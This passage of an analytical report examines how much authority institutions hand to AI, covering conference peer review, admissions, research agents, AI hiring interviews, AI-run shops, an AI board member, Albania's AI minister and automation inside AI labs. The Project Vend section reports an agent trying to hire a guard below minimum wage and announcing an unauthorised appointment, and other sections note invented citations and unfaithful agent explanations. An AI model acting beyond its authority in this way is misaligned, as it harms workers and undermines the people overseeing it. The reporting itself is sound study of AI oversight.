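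The AI review was labeled as such and gave no score or recommendation. Every paper also had at least two human reviews at that stage. Senior committee members and area chairs, experienced researchers who each handle a batch of papers, decided which papers to reject. They decided which of the remaining papers to accept after more human reviews and a reply from the authors.

The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, for spotting technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. The survey was voluntary, and authors liked the AI reviews more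 than committee members did.

Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The true share could be higher, since the trial with 50 analysts showed that people are bad at judging an AI's influence on them. Nobody can check this, because every paper had an AI review, leaving no comparison group.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The system found 64% of them, while a language model given a single prompt found 43%. The system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the errors concerning significance, which fits the complaint in the survey. The test did not measure how often the system criticised something that was right.

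### From advising reviewers to rejecting papers

The AI had a smaller role at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and the organisers could measure its influence better. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that commented on the human reviews instead of on the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages in the paper that already answered their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Area chairs never saw its comments, and reviewers could ignore them.

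A random half of the reviews were eligible for feedback from the agent. Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the agent's suggestions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agent rarely pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

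Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, gave AI much more authority. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) organised it to study AI agents as both authors and reviewers, and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Three AI models scored each of the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 174 papers that averaged below 4 were rejected on those scores. Human experts reviewed the other 79 without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers considered both sets of reviews before accepting 48 papers and rejecting 31.

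The three models differed widely in how strictly they scored papers. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. On papers that an expert had also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 2.7 points, compared with about one point for each of the other two models. Because the cut-off applied to the average of the three scores, a paper could pass with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their favourable results.

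Experts reviewed the 79 papers that passed, so they could correct the lenient model's mistakes. They did not review the other 174, so nobody found out whether the models had rejected good papers. The organisers could have sent experts a random sample of those 174 to estimate how many good papers were rejected.

The AI authors made mistakes too. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. Papers that reported at least 95% AI contribution at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers.

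### Rules for reviewers

ICML, another machine-learning conference, wrote two policies for its 2026 reviewers because its community disagreed about AI. Policy A banned language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their wording, but not to summarise the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors. In ICML's example of good practice, reviewers write down their own judgement outside the AI tool, then return to the tool for help with the wording. Making an independent judgement first may protect people from deferring to an agent.

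*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers had assigned the rules at random for a subset of papers and reviewers, and found that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. This is weak evidence about the effects of AI itself, because the difference in AI use between the two groups was smaller than the rules implied. Some reviewers used it despite the ban, and others probably didn't use it despite having permission.

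ICML enforced the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. It rejected 497 papers because the people reviewing in exchange for those submissions were among the 506. The conference admitted that its method might catch only the most careless users, and the survey suggests that many others were not caught.

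| Conference | What the AI did | Who decided on acceptance | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Commented on human reviews | People | No significant change |
| AAAI-26 | Wrote one unscored review per paper | People | Unknown, no comparison group |
| Agents4Science | Scored every complete paper | AI scores ruled out 174 papers, people decided on 79 | Unknown, no expert reviewed the 174 |
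| ICML 2026 | Helped some reviewers read papers and polish reviews | People | Almost none from the choice of rule |

ICLR 2026 let reviewers use a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for its output, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. A disclosure rule is easier to follow than ICML's, but an area chair can't tell from a disclosure whether the reviewer or the model formed the judgement. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, describes this problem at PREreview, a platform for reviews of research papers. PREreview expects people to write all reviews, but some reviewers properly declare their use of AI and then publish several reviews very quickly.

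The organisers of ICLR 2027 have moved AI to an earlier point in the process. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) announces that authors could get private AI feedback in September, before they submitted. Reviewers and area chairs never see this feedback. After a similar programme at ICML, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Using AI this way improves the papers submitted without changing how decisions on them are made.

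Two other conferences are bringing AI into the review itself. AISTATS 2027 will give authors an AI review alongside the human ones, according to the timetable in its *Call for Papers*. CHI 2027, a conference on human-computer interaction, will pilot several AI-assisted tools while people remain responsible (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*). Journals have mostly been stricter. In late 2025, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that journals and conferences prohibited AI reviewers, though the medical journal *NEJM AI* was already trying them in a fast-track process.

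### How good AI reviewers have become

Prohibition is harder to justify if AI reviews are better than human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

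The comparison probably favours the AI. The researchers allowed it at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained almost nine on average, and a reviewer limited to five will tend to leave out the weak ones. The papers were also all published in good journals, so the study doesn't show how well AI recognises a bad one. But the models tested are no longer the best available. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure King and Worthington could construct.

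The quality of a set of reviews depends on how much they overlap as well as on how good each one is. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms and two human reviewers on 3%, so a third person adds much more to a panel than a third model does. An AI reviewer is still useful alongside people, because about a quarter of its criticisms were ones that no person had raised.

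If many journals relied on the same few models, a rejected paper might also face the same objections at the next journal. At present, when one reviewer dislikes a paper for idiosyncratic reasons, its authors have a fair chance of finding another who doesn't.

### Admissions and marking

Admissions offices also have too much to read. Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that an AI model would replace one of the two people who scored each short essay in an application. The model and the remaining reader each score the essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff still decide whom to admit.

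This rule directs staff time to essays where the two scores conflict, which is sensible if the reader and the model make unrelated mistakes. But if an essay deserves an 8 and both give it a 5, no second person looks at it and the low score stands. A model that learns from essays people scored in past years will probably pick up some of their preferences, so shared mistakes are a serious possibility. Readers who can see the model's score before choosing their own may also drift towards it, and the resulting drop in disagreements would look like an improvement. The university could test for both problems by sending a random sample of essays with agreed scores to a second person who has seen neither score.

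Teachers who use AI to mark essays can usually change the marks, but they may be as short of time as the experts who checked an AI's marking in the study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues. A teacher with two hours to check 60 essays has two minutes for each, which is enough to notice an obviously wrong mark for a student they know, but not to judge whether an argument deserved 62 or 68.

Students check some of the AI's marking, because they see their marks and can appeal. But they appeal marks that seem too low and keep quiet about ones that are too high. A department that judges its AI by the number of appeals will learn about harsh mistakes but miss generous ones, and could end up with a more lenient system that no one chose.

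Burley also points out that teachers who routinely delegate feedback lose close contact with their students' work. A teacher who reads 60 essays will notice if half the class misunderstood the material from week four, which an agent could also report if someone thought to ask for it.

### What scientists hand over and what they keep

Individual researchers decide how much of their work to delegate to AI, often with little guidance. Aiken (2026) cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

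The scientists Ai2 interviewed were keen to give AI time-consuming tasks such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. They disagreed about other uses; according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some liked getting AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used AI on other people's unpublished work.

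Ai2 groups what the scientists wanted under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Checking the final answer covers only part of this, because a scientist may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. Ai2 proposes tests for such behaviour but has not yet developed them. The interviews were exploratory, and 17 people from one research network can't represent scientists in general, but they help show what a written grant of authority for a research agent should include.

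The right amount of delegation may depend on the person as well as the task. One early-career biologist chose to limit AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. Automating a familiar procedure may save an experienced scientist an afternoon, but a trainee would learn something by doing it without AI. A scheme that sorts decisions only by ambiguity and risk would treat both cases the same.

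Scientists already give AI some part in choosing research topics. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

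The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers against the original paper without telling ChatGPT. All three researchers are affiliated with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the study covers only people who had signed up for it.

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe the researcher's job as shifting from doing the work to directing and reviewing it. They expect the largest gains where someone can specify a correct result beforehand and have software test for it, as programmers do. In other work, a person still has to read the sources. An agent may find 50 references in ten minutes, but reading them at half an hour each takes a person 25 hours. Skipping that reading is risky because, Lotz and Wenzel report, when current models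 search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations are to real, relevant sources that don't support the specific claim.

Lotz and Wenzel suggest checking the tools once instead of every result. A laboratory tests a blood analyser against reference samples and then trusts it for that one job, and a research group could do the same with an image-analysis model or a database query. However, testing the tools doesn't cover the agent's choice of which tools to use and what to put into them, which differs for every task. People have to check those choices, which they can do only if the agent records a manageable number of steps and names a source for each. Complete records of an agent's reasoning are usually too long to read, and Lotz and Wenzel add that the agent's explanations don't reliably reflect how it reached its answer.

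A recent experiment supports the view that agents do best when software can check the result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 35 laboratories whose agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so an agent could check a result by running the code. Maier concludes that the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

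Some safeguards make people more willing to rely on an agent without necessarily making it safer. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), people accepted help from a data-analysis agent as long as it gave references, showed them its planned steps and let them intervene. References help only readers who open them, and the rate of unsupported claims that Lotz and Wenzel report is a good reason to open them.

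### Advising, student support and the "agentic professor"

Universities have long used software to monitor students. Burley cites a 2012 survey in which 93% of four-year institutions had early-alert systems, which use attendance, grades or behaviour to flag students at risk of failing. Staff then decide what to do. Georgia State University's chatbot, Pounce, works more independently, answering the vast majority of questions about enrolment and financial aid and passing a small number to staff.

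Nobody approves Pounce's individual answers, which seems reasonable for a question about a deadline. But any such arrangement is vulnerable to confident wrong answers, because the chatbot refers only the questions it can't answer to staff. If it wrongly tells a student that they are ineligible for aid, the student may never apply, and staff never see the case. An office could catch some of these errors by reading a random sample of the conversations the chatbot handled alone.

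Agents that make harder decisions are mostly proposals. Burley (2025) found no strong examples of truly autonomous systems in higher education and described a system that could handle complex, policy-sensitive decisions only as a projection. In *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education*, Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues (2026) propose a platform on which agents for students, teachers and administrators would share information and coordinate. They argue that today's separate tools can't do this, and that a linked system could adapt better to students with special educational needs.

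A post on a University of Kent blog, *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, imagines how an AI agent that handles students' requests for support could go wrong. The agent gives each request a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which service should deal with it. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case, but has dozens of others waiting. If a student writes about late coursework and mentions not sleeping for a week, and the summary omits the lack of sleep, the member of staff has no reason to question the low priority the agent assigned. The post therefore suggests giving reviewers the original message and making it as easy to reject a recommendation as to approve it.

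EDUCAUSE Review's *The Agentic Professor* (2026) imagines an AI instructor that works with a student across courses and over years. One author taught a first-year course on emerging technologies at the University of Rhode Island. Guest lecturers tended to talk about what interested them instead of the basics students needed, while a single teacher couldn't easily cover every subject. An agent could cover all the subjects and adapt to each student, which a lecturer with a large class doesn't have time to do. But an agent that taught, advised and assessed the same student for years would have more influence over that student's education than any professor has now, and fewer colleagues to disagree with it.

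Bhardwaj doubts that such systems would free up anyone's time. In *Universities should not be adopting AI to automate their own absurdities*, he predicts that they will speed up existing university bureaucracy and give academics a new layer of AI policies, forms and oversight roles to deal with. The safeguards in this field do tend to add work, since risk assessments, logs and sample checks all take staff time. His argument is strongest where the process wasn't worth doing, because automating it removes the main pressure to abolish it.

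### Capacity, consistency and academic judgement

The case for giving agents more academic work rests partly on the growth in submissions. AAAI's submissions doubled in a year, and its committee nearly tripled. Verma (2026), who is wary of machine evaluation, notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of this reviewing, almost always unpaid. Conferences can't keep adding reviewers forever, especially if AI also helps people write papers faster.

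Proponents can also point out that human review is inconsistent. Kim and colleagues recount that in 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A single model that applies the same criteria to every paper would probably be more consistent, but the choice of model would matter a great deal. With the Agents4Science cut-off of 4, the typical paper would have passed with Gemini as the only reviewer but failed with GPT-5.

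Some respondents to the AAAI survey thought that AI reviews undermined the trust and human effort that give peer review its value. Others worried that authors would write to suit the AI reviewer, or that people would lose the ability to review. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* similarly warns that automating routine research could weaken the training of future scientists. On this view, a university exists partly to train people to tell good work from bad, and better decisions from an agent wouldn't make up for having fewer people who learn to do this by reading papers, marking essays and defending their opinions to colleagues.

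This is a good argument for keeping some of the work, but not all of it. A doctoral student probably learns a lot from reviewing a first paper and very little from checking the references in a fortieth. The argument also doesn't justify peer review as people now practise it, since reviewers who secretly have a language model write their reports aren't learning much either. A conference could have junior reviewers write a few reports a year without AI, discuss them with a senior colleague, and leave most of the error-checking to software.

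Lotz and Wenzel also raise a concern about who sets a field's direction. Funders are receiving large numbers of proposals written with AI, and they cite a US analysis in which such proposals were closer in content to previously funded ones. If funders then use AI to assess these proposals, Lotz and Wenzel argue, people lose their part in setting goals. Suppose the university research office's agent learned its scoring from past winners. It would favour applications that resemble them, other agents would help applicants write similar ones, and the fund would gradually come to serve a purpose that no committee had chosen.

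For now, a compromise is fairly easy because AI reviewers are best at finding technical errors and weakest at judging novelty and importance, the judgements that critics most want people to make. But agents may become better than professors at predicting which projects will matter. A university that still wants people to choose projects would then have to argue that it has the right to make that choice, even when it chooses worse than an agent would.

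## Companies and public bodies

Companies and public bodies have let AI systems interview job applicants, run shops, make deals and sit on a board. An AI system's title is a poor guide to how much it decides. In one experiment, an AI interviewer with no power to hire anyone led to about 400 extra job offers. Albania, by contrast, appointed an AI minister for public procurement more than a year before it was ready to start building the procurement system the minister is supposed to supervise.

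### AI interviews, human decisions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happens when an AI conducts job interviews but people still choose whom to hire. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the rest choose between the two.

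The agent introduced itself as an AI, used the same interview guide as the recruiters, and told applicants that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
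| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still had the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). They surprised the company's recruiters, 48% of whom had predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, while only 13% expected them to raise it.

The recruiters don't seem to have made more offers simply by lowering their standards. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more workers who stayed at least a month. After human interviews, 53% of offers produced such a worker, so ten extra offers of the usual quality would have produced only five or six. The difference could be chance, but weaker hires should have made the number lower than that, not higher. In a later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026)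 add that the hired workers were no less productive. Still, a month is a short time to judge a hire.

The transcripts suggest that the AI did well because it covered more topics, reaching at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, whereas the AI did this in about 7%. Human interviewers were therefore often rejecting applicants before the official decision. Automating the interview left more of these decisions to the recruiter who reviewed the file and made the official decision.

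The AI controlled much of the information recruiters had. In a survey, 96% of recruiters said the interview mattered at least as much as the language test. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, mainly by rating more of them medium rather than low. When making offers to these applicants, they relied less on the interview scores and more on the language test.

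The higher scores may not be entirely due to the AI. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged conversations they had taken no part in. The company could separate these two effects by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another decide.

Most applicants were happy with the arrangement. Given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and applicants it interviewed were less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%), although only 14% of those invited completed the survey. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems disrupted another 7%. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so some of the work moved from interviewing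 to reviewing.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a second randomised hiring experiment, with 36,862 applicants, in which AI-assisted interviews raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points. These two large experiments are much better evidence than most companies have for their AI arrangements, but they don't show that AI interviews work for every job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent conversation can reward a way of speaking unrelated to job performance. Speaking well is a large part of call-centre work but matters less for an accountant.

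The AI in the interview experiment also made no recommendation for recruiters to defer to, whereas people in Wilson and colleagues' study followed biased hiring advice. A company that adds a "hire" or "reject" label to the same interviews would be using a different system and need to test it again.

### An AI shopkeeper with an AI boss

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, the startup behind the AI-run café in Stockholm. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a large loss.

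Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, which used newer models and better tools, and added shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. The AI agent, Claudius, found suppliers and set prices, but Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. This arrangement looks like the separation of management from control that Fama and Jensen recommend, but Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which lost the shop all the revenue from the sale. Anthropic suspects the shop may have started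 making money in spite of Seymour Cash.

The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they overlooked many of the same problems. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The second agent added an approval step, but neither agent had used the information that this employee supplied.

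Other limits held only because someone happened to be watching. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire an employee as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It stopped when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. Later, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. The project's overseers had to restore Seymour Cash. The ban on unapproved purchases was safer because it didn't depend on anyone noticing a message in time.

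Anthropic helped Claudius most by making it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, rather than by giving it an AI boss. The checks led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Anthropic's employees were often trying to trick the agent, so a normal shop might have fewer such problems, but it may also have fewer people interested enough to read the agent's messages.

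### Who fired the shop worker?

Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna more authority at Andon Market, its own shop in San Francisco, where Luna also chose the staff. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large orders the shop didn't need.

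Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protections. So the agent had authority over whom to hire, but the company took on the responsibilities of an employer.

Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but failed to apply it until someone told it to look the policy up. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Andon Labs had asked Luna to review the case. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance.

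If that account is right, people started the process and pushed it towards its result, so it is misleading to say that the AI fired someone. Most of the evidence so far concerns people approving what an agent has effectively decided. Here a company may have done the reverse by attributing to the agent a decision that people had largely shaped. A worker who wanted to challenge the dismissal would need to know what the guidance was.

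### Deals without approval

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents made deals without human approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of its employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each employee had a budget of $100 and a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and how their agent should negotiate. After the interview, nobody could intervene. The agents advertised items, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

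In terms of Fama and Jensen's steps, people set the purpose, and the agents initiated and ratified each deal. This arrangement mostly worked. Participants rated the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the interviews left gaps, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

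Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. This random assignment makes it possible to measure what a better agent was worth:

- People with Opus completed about two more deals on average.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more.
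- An Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.

The average price was only $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer an extra sum of roughly 12% of the average price. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People didn't notice, and their average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A set of 28 coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

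Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. A manager who writes tough instructions for a purchasing agent may therefore feel in control while the supplier gets a better price by using a better model.

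The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, and most of the items were cheap. Someone selling an old bike to a colleague may not care about $27. A company should care more, because if its agent overpays by $2.45 on each of 10,000 purchases, the company loses $24,500. Asking managers whether each deal seems fair would not reveal the loss. The company would have to compare its prices with market prices, or occasionally have a second model negotiate for the same goods.

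Anthropic says it doesn't recommend running agents this way in the real world. If the agents had asked for approval of each deal, that would have prevented the duplicate snowboard, but probably not the high prices, since participants saw nothing wrong with them even afterwards.

### One vote out of eight

An AI system can also have formal authority but little chance to use it. In September 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, elected an AI system called SKAI to its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls it an independent digital member with voting rights and says it analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and first took part in a meeting that October, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

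Samruk-Kazyna's board decides by simple majority, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Its current members are seven people, including the prime minister as chair, and an AI called SKAI. If all eight vote, a proposal needs five votes, so SKAI can change the outcome only when exactly four of the people are in favour. The state, as the fund's only shareholder, chooses the board's members.

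SKAI's advice could matter much more than its vote. The fund says that its board used AI in 2025 to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations. The board also held 16 of its 21 meetings that year in absentia, voting without gathering in person. A written analysis could therefore sway several directors before they voted. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, but attendance doesn't show whether it influenced anyone. To judge its influence, outsiders would need to see its analyses and votes and know what the directors thought beforehand.

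The description of SKAI as "independent" is also doubtful. A board is supposed to supervise the managers, but in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, the head of the fund's management describes SKAI as a wider AI system that the fund is developing for its group of companies. Whoever controls the model's data and instructions could influence its vote. A human director given misleading information by managers can at least resign or complain publicly.

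The fund has kept SKAI on the board. When a new member joined in April 2026, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange (KASE), reported that the board "consists of eight people". That count includes SKAI, so the board has seven human members.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports. The president's decree made Rama, an elected politician, responsible for setting up and running Diella from the start.

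Software doesn't take bribes, and a system that applies the same criteria to every bid could make it harder to favour a friend's company. But someone can still bribe the people who write the criteria, choose the data and maintain the software. By Diella's first anniversary, investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency that had developed it, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations don't show that Diella itself favoured anyone.

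The actor Anila Bisha says she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for the virtual minister Diella (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). She told journalists that her contract covered only a digital assistant on the government's online services platform. Tirana Times reports that she asked the court to suspend Diella as a minister until its final ruling.

The government's plans for procurement have become more modest. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, though an October 2026 headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* gave the timing as "within autumn". In November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system,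 Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports.

In Rama's plan, Diella would assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect documents themselves. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. People would make the decisions, with technology supporting every step.

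This division is sensible in principle and very different from the original announcement, but it would still give Diella a lot of influence. A specification can exclude every bidder but one before the evaluation begins, and an official who receives a ranked list of bids is in the same position as the grants committee in the research office. The government would need to publish both what Diella proposed and what officials decided for a losing bidder to see which had determined the outcome.

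### Can firms say who is responsible?

In all of these cases, it is roughly clear who was in charge, because the organisations were running experiments or seeking publicity. It is much harder to tell how many ordinary firms could say who is in charge of their agents. The company One New Zealand assigns every agent a named business owner, but one example doesn't show what is usual. Independent figures on responsibility are hard to find, and surveys by companies that sell agent-management software are a poor substitute, since those companies profit when firms feel they have lost control.

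A good survey would also have to ask about specific actions, not just whether a firm has a policy. It could pick ten recent actions by a firm's agents, such as a refund or a change to a customer's account, and ask two managers separately who could have stopped each one and who would answer for it. If they named the same person only four times out of ten, the firm would not really know who was responsible, even if it had a policy. Firms could also use this test themselves, and it would take an afternoon.

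### Taking work back

Companies sometimes return work to people after giving it to AI. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, including refunds and disputes, and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. He said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered.

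This was only a partial reversal. Klarna kept the assistant but wanted customers to be able to reach a person whenever they liked, which would in effect let them take a case away from the AI.

The company gave this reason even though its early figures had looked excellent. A firm can easily count chats and wages, but a customer who leaves after a bad answer may never explain why. A firm that wants to know whether to take a decision back from an agent therefore has to measure the quality of the agent's work from the beginning, as well as the quantity.

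Reversal also depends on having people who can take over from the agent. A company can recruit and train customer service staff in weeks, but replacing experienced buyers or engineers would take much longer, so a firm that gives their decisions to an agent should keep a few of them doing the work.

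## AI laboratories

Klarna gave its customers back a way to reach a person, but the companies that build the most capable AI models are delegating more work to AI agents. They have delegated more of their own work than any other institution described so far. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues collected these figures for Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the software that monitors them.

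They call the process "handoff" and track it across four functions. Execution corresponds to what Fama and Jensen call implementation, direction-setting to initiation, and authorisation to ratification. Review is mostly monitoring, but it also includes checking an agent's plans before the agent carries them out.

| Function | What it covers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing code, preparing training data, running experiments | Agents do most of it |
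| Review | Watching agents for harmful behaviour, checking their plans and results | Mostly automated |
| Direction-setting | Choosing research questions and experiments | People choose the questions, agents design more of the experiments |
| Authorisation | Approving large training runs, releases and changes to oversight | People decide |

### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits, and by November 2026 it was above 90%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generated half of all new code at Google by early 2026.

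How much AI speeds up a laboratory depends on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they could without it, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

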